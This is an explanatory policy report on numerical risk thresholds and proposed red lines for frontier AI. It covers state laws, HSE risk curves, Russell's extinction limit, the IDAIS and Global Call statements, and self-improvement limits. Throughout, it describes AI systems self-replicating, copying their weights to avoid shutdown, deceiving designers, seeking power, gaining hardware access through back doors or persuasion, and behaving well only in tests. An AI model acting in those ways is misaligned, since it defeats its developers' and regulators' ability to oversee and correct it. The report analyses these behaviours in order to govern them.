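Two American states have set numerical thresholds for severity. One is California, where Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (quoted in a California Assembly analysis, September 2025).

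The definition covers only certain kinds of incident. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these include a model helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful activities of the federal government.

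New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures. Its original version defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier draft of California's bill also set a higher figure, requiring more than 100 casualties, according to another California Assembly analysis.

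Both definitions describe a kind of accident, in HSE's terms, but neither includes a probability. "Foreseeable and material" excludes fanciful risks, but lawyers could dispute whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is material. The definitions mainly determine which dangers a developer has to write about, and don't make it illegal to release a model above some level of risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both laws leave developers to explain their own approach to setting thresholds.

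The definitions also miss harm that accumulates, because they count only harm from a single incident. If a model helped a hundred poisoners kill one person each in separate attacks, the deaths would not meet the definition, even though they would total about twice the threshold.

Fifty casualties is far below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which requires effects comparable to those of COVID-19, when millions of people died. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and Meta's top threshold describe the harm only as catastrophic. xAI's numerical limits apply to a model's answers rather than to casualties.

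### A worked example

Besides setting limits on the risk to each individual, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE turned that judgement into a guideline for single industrial sites, but warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. An AI-assisted attack differs even more from an industrial accident, so the calculation below only illustrates what setting such a limit would involve.

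To extend the criterion to larger disasters, someone has to decide how quickly the tolerated frequency should fall as the number of deaths grows. If N is the number of deaths, one formula is:

tolerated frequency per year = 1/5,000 × (50/N)^k

When k is 1, the frequency falls in proportion to the deaths. When k is 2, it falls with their square.

| Deaths in one event | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
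| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |

With k = 1, a death counts the same however many other people die with it. An event that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and so does one that kills 50,000 people once in 5 million years. With k = 2, the limit for the larger event is an average of 0.00001 deaths a year. Choosing that curve means treating each death in the larger disaster as a thousand times as important as a death in the smaller one.

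One reason to give large accidents extra weight is that a disaster that kills 50,000 people in one city may overwhelm its hospitals and bring down its government, while the same number of deaths spread over many years would not. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* notes that a steeper line favours designs that are less likely to cause very large accidents. But in its since-withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE assumed a slope equivalent to k = 1 and preferred to judge sites by expected deaths because research had questioned the extra weight on large accidents. Better accident data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values. The choice of slope changes the limit for 50,000 deaths by a factor of 1,000.

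No current test could verify that an AI model meets either limit. To be 95% confident, from observation alone, that an event happens less than once in 5 million years, people would need to observe about 15 million years without it. For once in 5 billion years, they would need about 15 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

Engineers can justify very small numbers without waiting that long. They measure how often individual parts fail and, where the failures are independent, multiply the rates. If an aircraft has two independent systems that each fail in one in 30,000 flight-hours, both will fail in about one in 900 million. This method is harder to apply to AI safeguards, because a trick that gets past one filter may well get past the next, and attackers keep looking for such tricks.

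Tests of the safeguards also fall far short of measuring the risk. If testers make 10,000 independent attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model and all of them fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 attempts in 10,000 would succeed. They would still need to know how many attackers there are, how often those attackers will try and what they could do with the instructions.

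### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said in pre-trial testimony in December 2025 that humanity would accept an extinction risk of close to 1 in 100 million a year as reasonable. He compared this limit with the background risk from asteroids. PC Gamer quoted the testimony in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

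He had also derived the figure by comparison with nuclear power. He told the interviewer in Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if people accept a 1-in-10-million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is lenient by the standards of the curves above. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 160 million times the 50 deaths in HSE's guideline. Even with k = 1, the tolerated frequency would be 1 in 800 billion a year, so Russell's limit is 8,000 times more permissive. It would allow an average of 80 deaths a year worldwide, not counting the loss of all future generations. This calculation extends a guideline for a single industrial site far beyond its intended use, and a whole technology might reasonably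 be allowed more risk than a chemical plant. Still, accepting Russell's limit doesn't require an unusual aversion to large disasters.

Many people in the industry think the actual risk is far higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Spread evenly over that period, this is at least 1% a year, or about a million times Russell's limit.

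### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

One objection is that these estimates are guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and thinks any estimate is a wild guess. The estimates may also refer to different outcomes, because some people use "doom" for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Russell himself testified that he did not know where the widely quoted estimates came from, and that a reliable one is very difficult to produce because people don't understand how the systems work.

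The difficulty extends to risks other than extinction. Koessler and colleagues note that there have been few incidents to learn from, and that companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence about who might misuse them. A developer estimating the number of would-be attackers may therefore lack the most important evidence.

According to HSE's account of nuclear safety, many experts once thought that the risks of nuclear power were also too uncertain to quantify and too hard for the public to grasp. HSE published figures anyway because it believed that people worried about a danger ought to have accurate information about it. This is a good reason to publish estimates of AI risk too, along with how uncertain they are. But nuclear engineers could test parts such as pumps and valves, and nobody has an equivalent test for most of the steps by which a chatbot might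 contribute to a pandemic.

Breaking a risk into steps can help assessors estimate it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of a biological attack: coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust the answer to get a model approved. But errors multiply across the stages, so if all five assessors underestimate their stage by half, the final estimate will be 32 times too low.

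Estimates can also be useful without being precise. If a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and experts' guesses of a lorry's weight range from 50 to 500 tonnes, the driver shouldn't cross. Hubinger's estimate could be 1,000 times too high and the risk would still be far above Russell's limit. Even LeCun's view, that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, doesn't imply a risk below 1 in 100 million a year. The argument's weakness is that the experts might all be making the same mistake, since none of them has seen an extinction.

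### Safety margins and proxies

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity treat the uncertainty as a reason to set limits early. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They say developers should act when a model increases a risk "substantially", meaning more than detectably but not necessarily severely. For a model whose weights will be public, they suggest a capability threshold well below human expert level, perhaps halfway to it.

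Raman and colleagues also suggest running a larger trial when a test result is too uncertain to show that a model is below the threshold. Suppose a company has set a limit of 5 percentage points on how much a model can increase novices' success at a laboratory task. Its trial finds an increase of 4 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 7. The estimate is below the limit, but the true increase could plausibly be above it.

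They argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because people can bypass nearly all of them or remove them by further training. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which take safeguards into account. The argument was strong when they made it, and it remains strong for models with open weights, which a developer can't recall. It would be weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own servers if its safeguards had become hard to bypass.

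Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk much more broadly than the companies do. Their definition covers inequality and unwelcome changes to a society's values as well as deaths and economic loss, and the risks they consider include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. For misinformation and other harms that build up gradually, they think restricting particular uses may be the right response, rather than halting a model's development. They want governments to decide how severe a harm is acceptable and developers to keep their models within that limit.

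A safety margin only helps if it is larger than the error in the risk estimate. Setting a limit ten times as strict protects people when an estimate is five times too low, but not when it is a thousand times too low. Stricter limits also block more models that would have been safe.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy instead of estimating probabilities. This makes testing easier, but they still have to decide how much risk to tolerate. A company that acts when a model can help science graduates make a biological weapon, but not when it can help only experienced virologists, has judged how many people can safely have that help. Because it hasn't stated the number, nobody can check whether it tolerates ten times as much risk from cyberattacks.

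### Making the developer prove it

Russell would place the burden of resolving the uncertainty on developers. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. According to Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he has since said that developers should show that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined numerical threshold.

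Under such a rule, the regulator doesn't have to know the probability of disaster. The developer must show that the risk is low enough before it releases the system. This is a better reply than the others because ignorance about the risk no longer favours release. It also gives companies a reason to pay for research that would reduce that ignorance.

But no developer could currently prove that its system has less than a 1-in-100-million chance of causing extinction each year. For advanced systems, the rule would therefore amount to a ban until the science improves, and so would a limit of 1 in a million. For now, the argument is about whether to stop developing these systems, and the exact number will matter only once somebody can build one that might pass. Russell accepts this consequence. He testified that, given how little anyone knows about making these systems safe, making them more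 capable "doesn't seem like a sensible move".

Opponents can reply that a ban also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a less strict limit, and drug regulators accept some deaths from drugs that save many more lives. But the comparison with drugs is limited because nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction the way a patient can usually refuse a risky drug.

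Companies and regulators could use the numbers less drastically in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when an estimate exceeds a risk threshold, the company could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release, or commission more tests by outsiders. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would then cause an unnecessary review or a missed one, but it would not by itself determine whether the model was released. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the threshold, since the public bears the risk.

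## The red lines that scientists and campaigners propose

Russell wants developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. In March 2024 he signed a joint statement that combines this demand with a list of specific red lines. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the list in Beijing, at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Russell had started the series the year before with Yoshua Bengio and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

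### The Beijing statement

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, and the signatories planned to add more at later meetings.

| Red line | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building a new system at least about as able as itself |
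| Power seeking | A system that acts to "unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that would "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that breaches the treaties on biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out cyberattacks by itself, if they cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
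| Deception | A system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines |

All five are behaviour red lines, but they limit different things. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so a model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack but always refuses would still cross the line. The line on power seeking limits only what a system does. The line on weapons concerns a system's effect on other people, so a developer could argue that a model that contains extensive knowledge of nerve agents complies if nobody can extract it. The line on deception also protects the other four, because a test for self-replication is unreliable if the model can hide its ability from the testers.

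*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, lists 25 people who signed the Beijing statement. Three of them, Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Other signatories include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, ByteDance's head of research, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. The page lists no Western signatory as an employee of a large AI developer. A chief executive's signature is weak evidence of what a company will do, since Zhipu also joined the Seoul commitments but was missing from METR's list of published safety frameworks.

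The signatories wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines through, for example, rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Tests provide much weaker evidence than proofs. If testers try and fail a thousand times to get a model to copy itself, they have learned that it rarely does so under similar conditions. A proof would also cover conditions that nobody thought to test.

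They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and to deny access to global markets unless an international audit found that a country's rules met the common standard. They wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the model's design makes harm improbable, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training. Gardels reproduces these recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. At the earlier Beijing meeting,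 the scientists had asked for a demonstration that systems would not cross the lines, but a safety case has to show only "a low probability of harm". Developers are more likely to meet that standard, but the scientists did not specify how low the probability must be, so someone still has to decide.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Whether such systems had crossed the Beijing red line on deception depends on what "consistently" means in that line. They called for verifiable global red lines and an international body to coordinate the checking.

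The 2026 meeting, in London, concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Participants warned that within a year, people with very little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards on frontier models. Two years earlier, many of the same people had said that no AI system should be able to carry out such attacks by itself, and by 2026 they were also planning what to do if that limit failed.

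### The Global Call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which is four paragraphs long, drew a much wider coalition but makes a less specific demand. The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and say that people may find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI. They ask governments to set "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. These would build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments. The organisers deliberately left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most heads of state and many organisations.

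The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers among its signatories. Ahmet Üzümcü, the former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, signed it. Several employees of companies that the red lines would bind signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was the only leading model developer to sign as an organisation.

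The organisers define red lines as internationally agreed prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, but they use the term more loosely when they say that companies have begun to put red lines into practice in their own safety frameworks. No government agreed to those frameworks, and companies can rewrite them.

They offer ten examples, sorted into uses and behaviours:

| Kind | Subject | What the example would prohibit |
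|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear weapons | Giving AI the authority to launch them or to make critical command decisions |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Using them to kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
| Use | Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Use | Impersonation | Deceiving users into thinking that an AI system is human |
| Use | Children | Generating child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
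| Use | Persuasion | Deploying AI that persuades better than human experts to manipulate large populations |
| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | The uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that facilitates their development |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation |
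| Behaviour | Termination | Developing AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it |

The organisers' sorting is rough. They list releasing a cyberattack agent as a behaviour, although it is something a person does. The example on persuasion mixes a capability with a use, and as worded it would let a company sell a superhumanly persuasive chatbot until somebody used it to manipulate a population. Some participants at a December 2025 workshop in London wanted a stricter rule that would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs, or make users fall in love with it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users.

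The campaign endorses none of the ten examples, so someone who cares only about autonomous weapons and someone who cares only about self-replication can both sign. This helps explain how the coalition grew so large. The 300 signatures are therefore evidence of support for having red lines, but provide little evidence of how much support any particular one has.

The organisers' evidence of agreement on content comes from six workshops they held in five countries. They report that the same six subjects came up independently at every one:

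- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This list includes all four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must consider. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which describes the London workshop of 76 experts from 16 countries, uses seven headings. It treats manipulation and children's safety as one subject. It also adds human rights and justice, and AI control of critical infrastructure. However, the participants did not reach full consensus on the specific lines. The organisers also chose whom to invite, so agreement among the participants is weak evidence that governments would agree.

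People also agree much more easily on the subject of a red line than on its limit. Hardly anyone wants AI to help make chemical weapons. The London participants discussed forbidding any answer that could help a malicious person make one, which might include much of what chemistry students are taught. The Beijing line forbids only a substantial increase in someone's ability to design one.

### Superintelligence and self-improvement

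Two later statements contain more definite demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

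Russell also signed, and described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description fits the condition about scientific consensus, but the condition about the public goes further. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligent system would be safe, the prohibition would hold until the public wanted one. This second condition requires people's consent because a technology that could displace them from most of their work would change everyone's life, whether they liked it or not.

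Neither condition specifies who decides whether it has been met. Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans polled thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. But the institute did not say how much support would count as strong buy-in, or which scientists would have to agree.

The prohibition is also hard to apply in time, because it defines superintelligence by what the finished system can do, and a developer may not know that until after training. A regulator would need an earlier warning sign. One candidate is AI that improves AI, because many people expect superintelligence to arise that way.

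On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the two organisers of the Global Call and a third group, AI Safety Connect, asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a far smaller and more specialised group than the one behind the Global Call. The signatories object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to start from those limits and set a common threshold that outsiders verify. An independent authority could enforce the threshold even for models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a company can automate its research without releasing anything.

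The statement asks for a limit but does not say where the limit should be.

### Whether the line can be made exact

Self-replication and self-improvement appear together in the Beijing statement and in the Global Call's examples. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a way to define such a line precisely. Experts first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then work through the cases in between until little doubt remains.

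The post describes self-replication as a promising subject for this treatment and power seeking as a difficult one. It tentatively defines power seeking as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That definition might cover an assistant installing a new program to finish its user's accounts.

A red line against self-replication is comparatively easy to draw. It would clearly allow an engineer to back up a model's weights and clearly forbid a model from copying its own weights to a stranger's server to avoid shutdown. The case is less clear when a user tells an AI agent to finish a job quickly and it starts fifty copies of itself to share the work, because the user approved the job but never thought about copies. A regulator could settle this case by allowing copies only on machines that the developer has set aside for them, and an auditor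 could check the server logs.

The Beijing wording is harder to apply because it forbids the ability to replicate, and ability depends on access as well as skill. Any agent that can run commands on a computer can copy a file, including its own weights if it can reach them. The same model could therefore breach the line on one server but not on another. The London participants discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them, which would turn the line into a rule about permissions. They also warned that a capable model might find a back door or persuade a person to give it access.

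A red line on self-improvement is much harder to define. The Beijing statement and the Global Call word it differently, and the London workshop discussed a ban on systems that update their own weights as they run. Some quite ordinary cases would cross the line under one wording but not another.

| Practice | Beijing statement | Global Call | London workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A music app's recommendation system adjusts itself after every click | Over the line, unless its designers' original approval is enough | Probably allowed, because the improvement is small | Over the line |
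| Engineers use AI to write code for training the next model, and check every change | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI agents design and train a successor, and a manager signs off the plan | Over the line if the agents needed no human help | Over the line only if the agents could have gone ahead without the signature | Allowed |
| AI agents train a more capable successor without anyone's approval | Over the line | Over the line, if a successor counts as the system improving itself | Allowed |

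The London wording is the easiest to check, since an engineer can see whether a system's weights change while it runs. But it would ban the music app and permit the automated laboratory, whose agents train a new model without changing their own weights.

The Beijing wording covers the automated laboratory only because of the word "assistance". If a signature counts as assistance, a company can comply by paying somebody to sign. But if a person has to help at every step, the red line also covers research methods that nobody considers dangerous, such as leaving a program to try thousands of training settings overnight and keep the best. The London participants raised a similar problem about weapons, where an inspector can hardly tell whether the officer in charge is making a judgment or just approving whatever the machine recommends.

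They also pointed out that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit will look arbitrary. IST, a security and technology think tank, expects self-improvement to come from many gains that build on each other, in the models, their tools and the way agents work together. A laboratory might speed up a great deal just by giving its existing model better tools, and a rule about model weights would not cover that.

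Another approach is to limit the speed of progress, however a company achieves it. Anthropic's threshold partly works this way, since the company can meet it by doubling the rate of progress. The September signatories want governments to build on company limits like this one. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, so if governments had made it binding immediately, the company would have been over the limit within seven weeks.

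An outsider would struggle to confirm Anthropic's claim, which relied on what the company expected from future models. An auditor would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without automation, using records of experiments, computing power and staff time that only Anthropic holds. This is why AI Safety Connect and the other signatories want auditors to choose what they examine and to publish what they find.

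An auditor with that access could measure simpler things, such as the share of experiments that no person chose or the share of changes to the training code that no person read. A limit of 50% on either would be exact but arbitrary. The alcohol limit for drivers is also arbitrary, but it works because police can measure alcohol and years of crash data show that the danger rises with it. Nobody has comparable evidence that the danger from self-improvement rises with the share of automated experiments. For now, a regulator who wants an exact line against self-improvement has to choose a proxy without knowing how well it tracks the risk.

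### Vagueness and verification

Critics of red lines can therefore say that the campaigners agree on a phrase but would disagree about the details. The organisers of the Global Call reply that specialists in each field should work out the details. They point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began listing possible misuses of AI in a report in March 2026. This is a good reply for chemical weapons, because treaties already define what is forbidden, and several London participants thought that courts could extend the existing bans to AI without a new treaty. The reply is weaker for self-improvement, which has no treaty to extend and no agreed unit of measurement.

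Even an exact line is of little use if nobody can tell who has crossed it. The post on the OECD's website concedes that developers probably cannot yet prove that their systems will stay within a behaviour red line. The Future Society adds that a model may behave well in tests but pursue other goals elsewhere. Supporters answer that a company without such proof should redesign the system or not build it. That answer is consistent, but it turns many of the proposed lines into bans on current methods, which may go further than some signatories intended.

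Checking whether another country is keeping to a red line is a separate difficulty. The scientists at Venice proposed outside audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wants governments to invest in such verification hardware so that China and the United States could one day make a deal. The hardware might reveal that a data centre had carried out a large training run, but it would be much less likely to reveal whether a person or an AI system had designed the model. The London participants also noted that developers may come to need far less computing power for the same result.

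Two treaties that the campaign cites as precedents show how much inspection matters. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme after signing it.

### Rivals who ignore the line

Another objection to red lines is that careless developers gain when careful ones stop, the same concern behind Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. The London participants expected governments and companies to use the race with China to justify exemptions. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin likewise thinks competing incentives within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely.

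The Beijing signatories proposed making market access depend on compliance. This would put pressure on a company that sells its models abroad, but very little on a military laboratory. Campaigners can also point to signs that China would take part. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials, including a call by Premier Li Qiang in July 2025 for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". Such statements are easy to make, though, and President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

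The Global Call's organisers argue more convincingly that rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. A model that copies itself across the internet against its developer's wishes is no use to the developer's own country, so a government gives up almost nothing by banning it. But a government that believes it can control self-improvement may expect an enormous lead from it, and the more confident it is, the less it will want to stop. The shared interest is therefore strongest for replication, which is also the easier half of the red line to define.

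### Resilience instead of prohibition

Some researchers have different priorities from the campaigners. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences against AI risks, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". Resilience means that society can absorb an attack or accident and recover, for example because hospitals keep working when their computers fail. The three researchers do not argue against red lines in the essay.

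Kapoor and colleagues take this position because they expect AI to transform society slowly. They think slow change by people and organisations will delay AI's effects more than any limit on what the models can do. If they are right, there will usually be time to notice a danger and respond to it.

Resilience has a practical advantage over every red line on the campaigners' lists because it doesn't depend on agreement between countries. A country can secure its water supply whatever its rivals do, and the work helps whether or not the attacker's AI system complied with a treaty. The scientists at the 2026 London dialogue seem to have accepted much of this argument for cyberattacks.

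It is a weaker substitute where recovery may be impossible. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but people who have permanently lost control of an AI system have no equivalent remedy. Campaigners put most weight on such cases. They still have to show that the danger is realistic, which is one of Gardiner's conditions for choosing the cautious option. The disagreement here is mainly over whether AI that improves AI could move faster than institutions can respond. Kapoor and colleagues list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things on which society needs more evidence. The September signatories think AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that waiting for the evidence would mean letting companies run the experiment.

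## What governments have agreed to rule out

Most of these campaigns call on governments to agree on international limits. Governments have already agreed on a few, but these restrict what people may do with AI rather than what a model may be able to do, and most are not legally binding.

Three texts come closest to prohibitions. UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Two months later, the US and Chinese presidents took a common position on AI and nuclear weapons, recorded in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

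| Text | Subject | Exact wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Social scoring and mass surveillance | AI systems "should not be used" for them | None: states apply it "on a voluntary basis" |
| Council of Europe treaty | Uses that a party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" | Binding on states that join |
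| US readout of the meeting with Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | None |

### Social scoring and surveillance

UNESCO's limit is broader than the EU's because it covers social scoring and mass surveillance without conditions. The EU bans social scoring only when it leads to certain kinds of bad treatment, and Article 5 contains no general ban on mass surveillance. But UNESCO only recommends that states pass whatever laws they need, so a country that scores its citizens breaks no obligation. The passage also defines neither practice, so a government can accept the limit and still deny that its camera network amounts to mass surveillance.

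The same recommendation states that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Some exceptions seem sensible, since few patients would want a doctor to approve every shock from an AI-controlled defibrillator. But the passage does not list any exceptions, so a government could claim one for a weapon.

The Council of Europe's treaty legally requires governments to consider banning uses of AI that they believe violate human rights, but not to ban them. Suppose a country's police use AI to predict which residents will commit crimes. The government must consider a ban only if it believes this violates human rights, and even then it may decide that stricter supervision is enough. Two countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same software and both comply with the treaty.

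The police would still face some legal limits, because the treaty also requires each party to keep its use of AI consistent with its existing human rights obligations. But the treaty has no list of prohibited practices like the one in Article 5, which decides some cases in advance.

Parties also have a good deal of freedom to decide what the treaty covers. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

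The treaty exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. That qualification could matter if a model escapes during testing, a case in which lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act applies.

The parties could later add a list of bans. The preamble refers to further agreements on specific issues, and a conference of the parties may consider amendments. Within two years of joining, each party must report on how it is applying the treaty.

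### Human control of nuclear weapons

The nuclear statement has no legal force, but it came from the leaders of the two strongest AI powers. Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

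The most obvious reason for this limit is the severity of the outcome. People don't need to estimate how often an AI system would launch missiles by mistake to conclude that it should not have the authority to launch them.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar signals, classify them as an attack and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little other information. UN secretary-general António Guterres objects to this wider role too. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning to the Security Council on 24 November that integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems could lead to catastrophe.

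Biden left office two months after the meeting, and a summary of a conversation doesn't bind the next president. Still, no country gets an advantage from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the statement supports the argument of the Global Call's organisers that rivals can agree on a limit when neither would gain much by crossing it.

Only one of the three texts is binding, and it is the only one that doesn't name a forbidden use. This is probably because a government can easily support a ban on something like mass surveillance if it alone decides whether to obey. The EU did make a specific list binding, but its members already shared a legislature and a court.

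### The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul

For catastrophic risks, governments tried to agree on thresholds instead of bans. On 22 May 2024, the day after 16 companies made their commitments in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). This was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The US signed, but China, which took part in the discussions, did not.

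The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds. Their ambition was to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They recognised two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks:

- meaningfully helping "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example through deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval

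The second item resembles the red lines on deception and self-replication that scientists agreed on in Beijing two months earlier. The scientists wanted no system to cross those lines, while the ministers said only that such abilities could pose severe risks and that developers should have appropriate safeguards. The ministers' first item is narrower than the Beijing line on weapons because it leaves out help to governments. They did, however, reaffirm the importance of the treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

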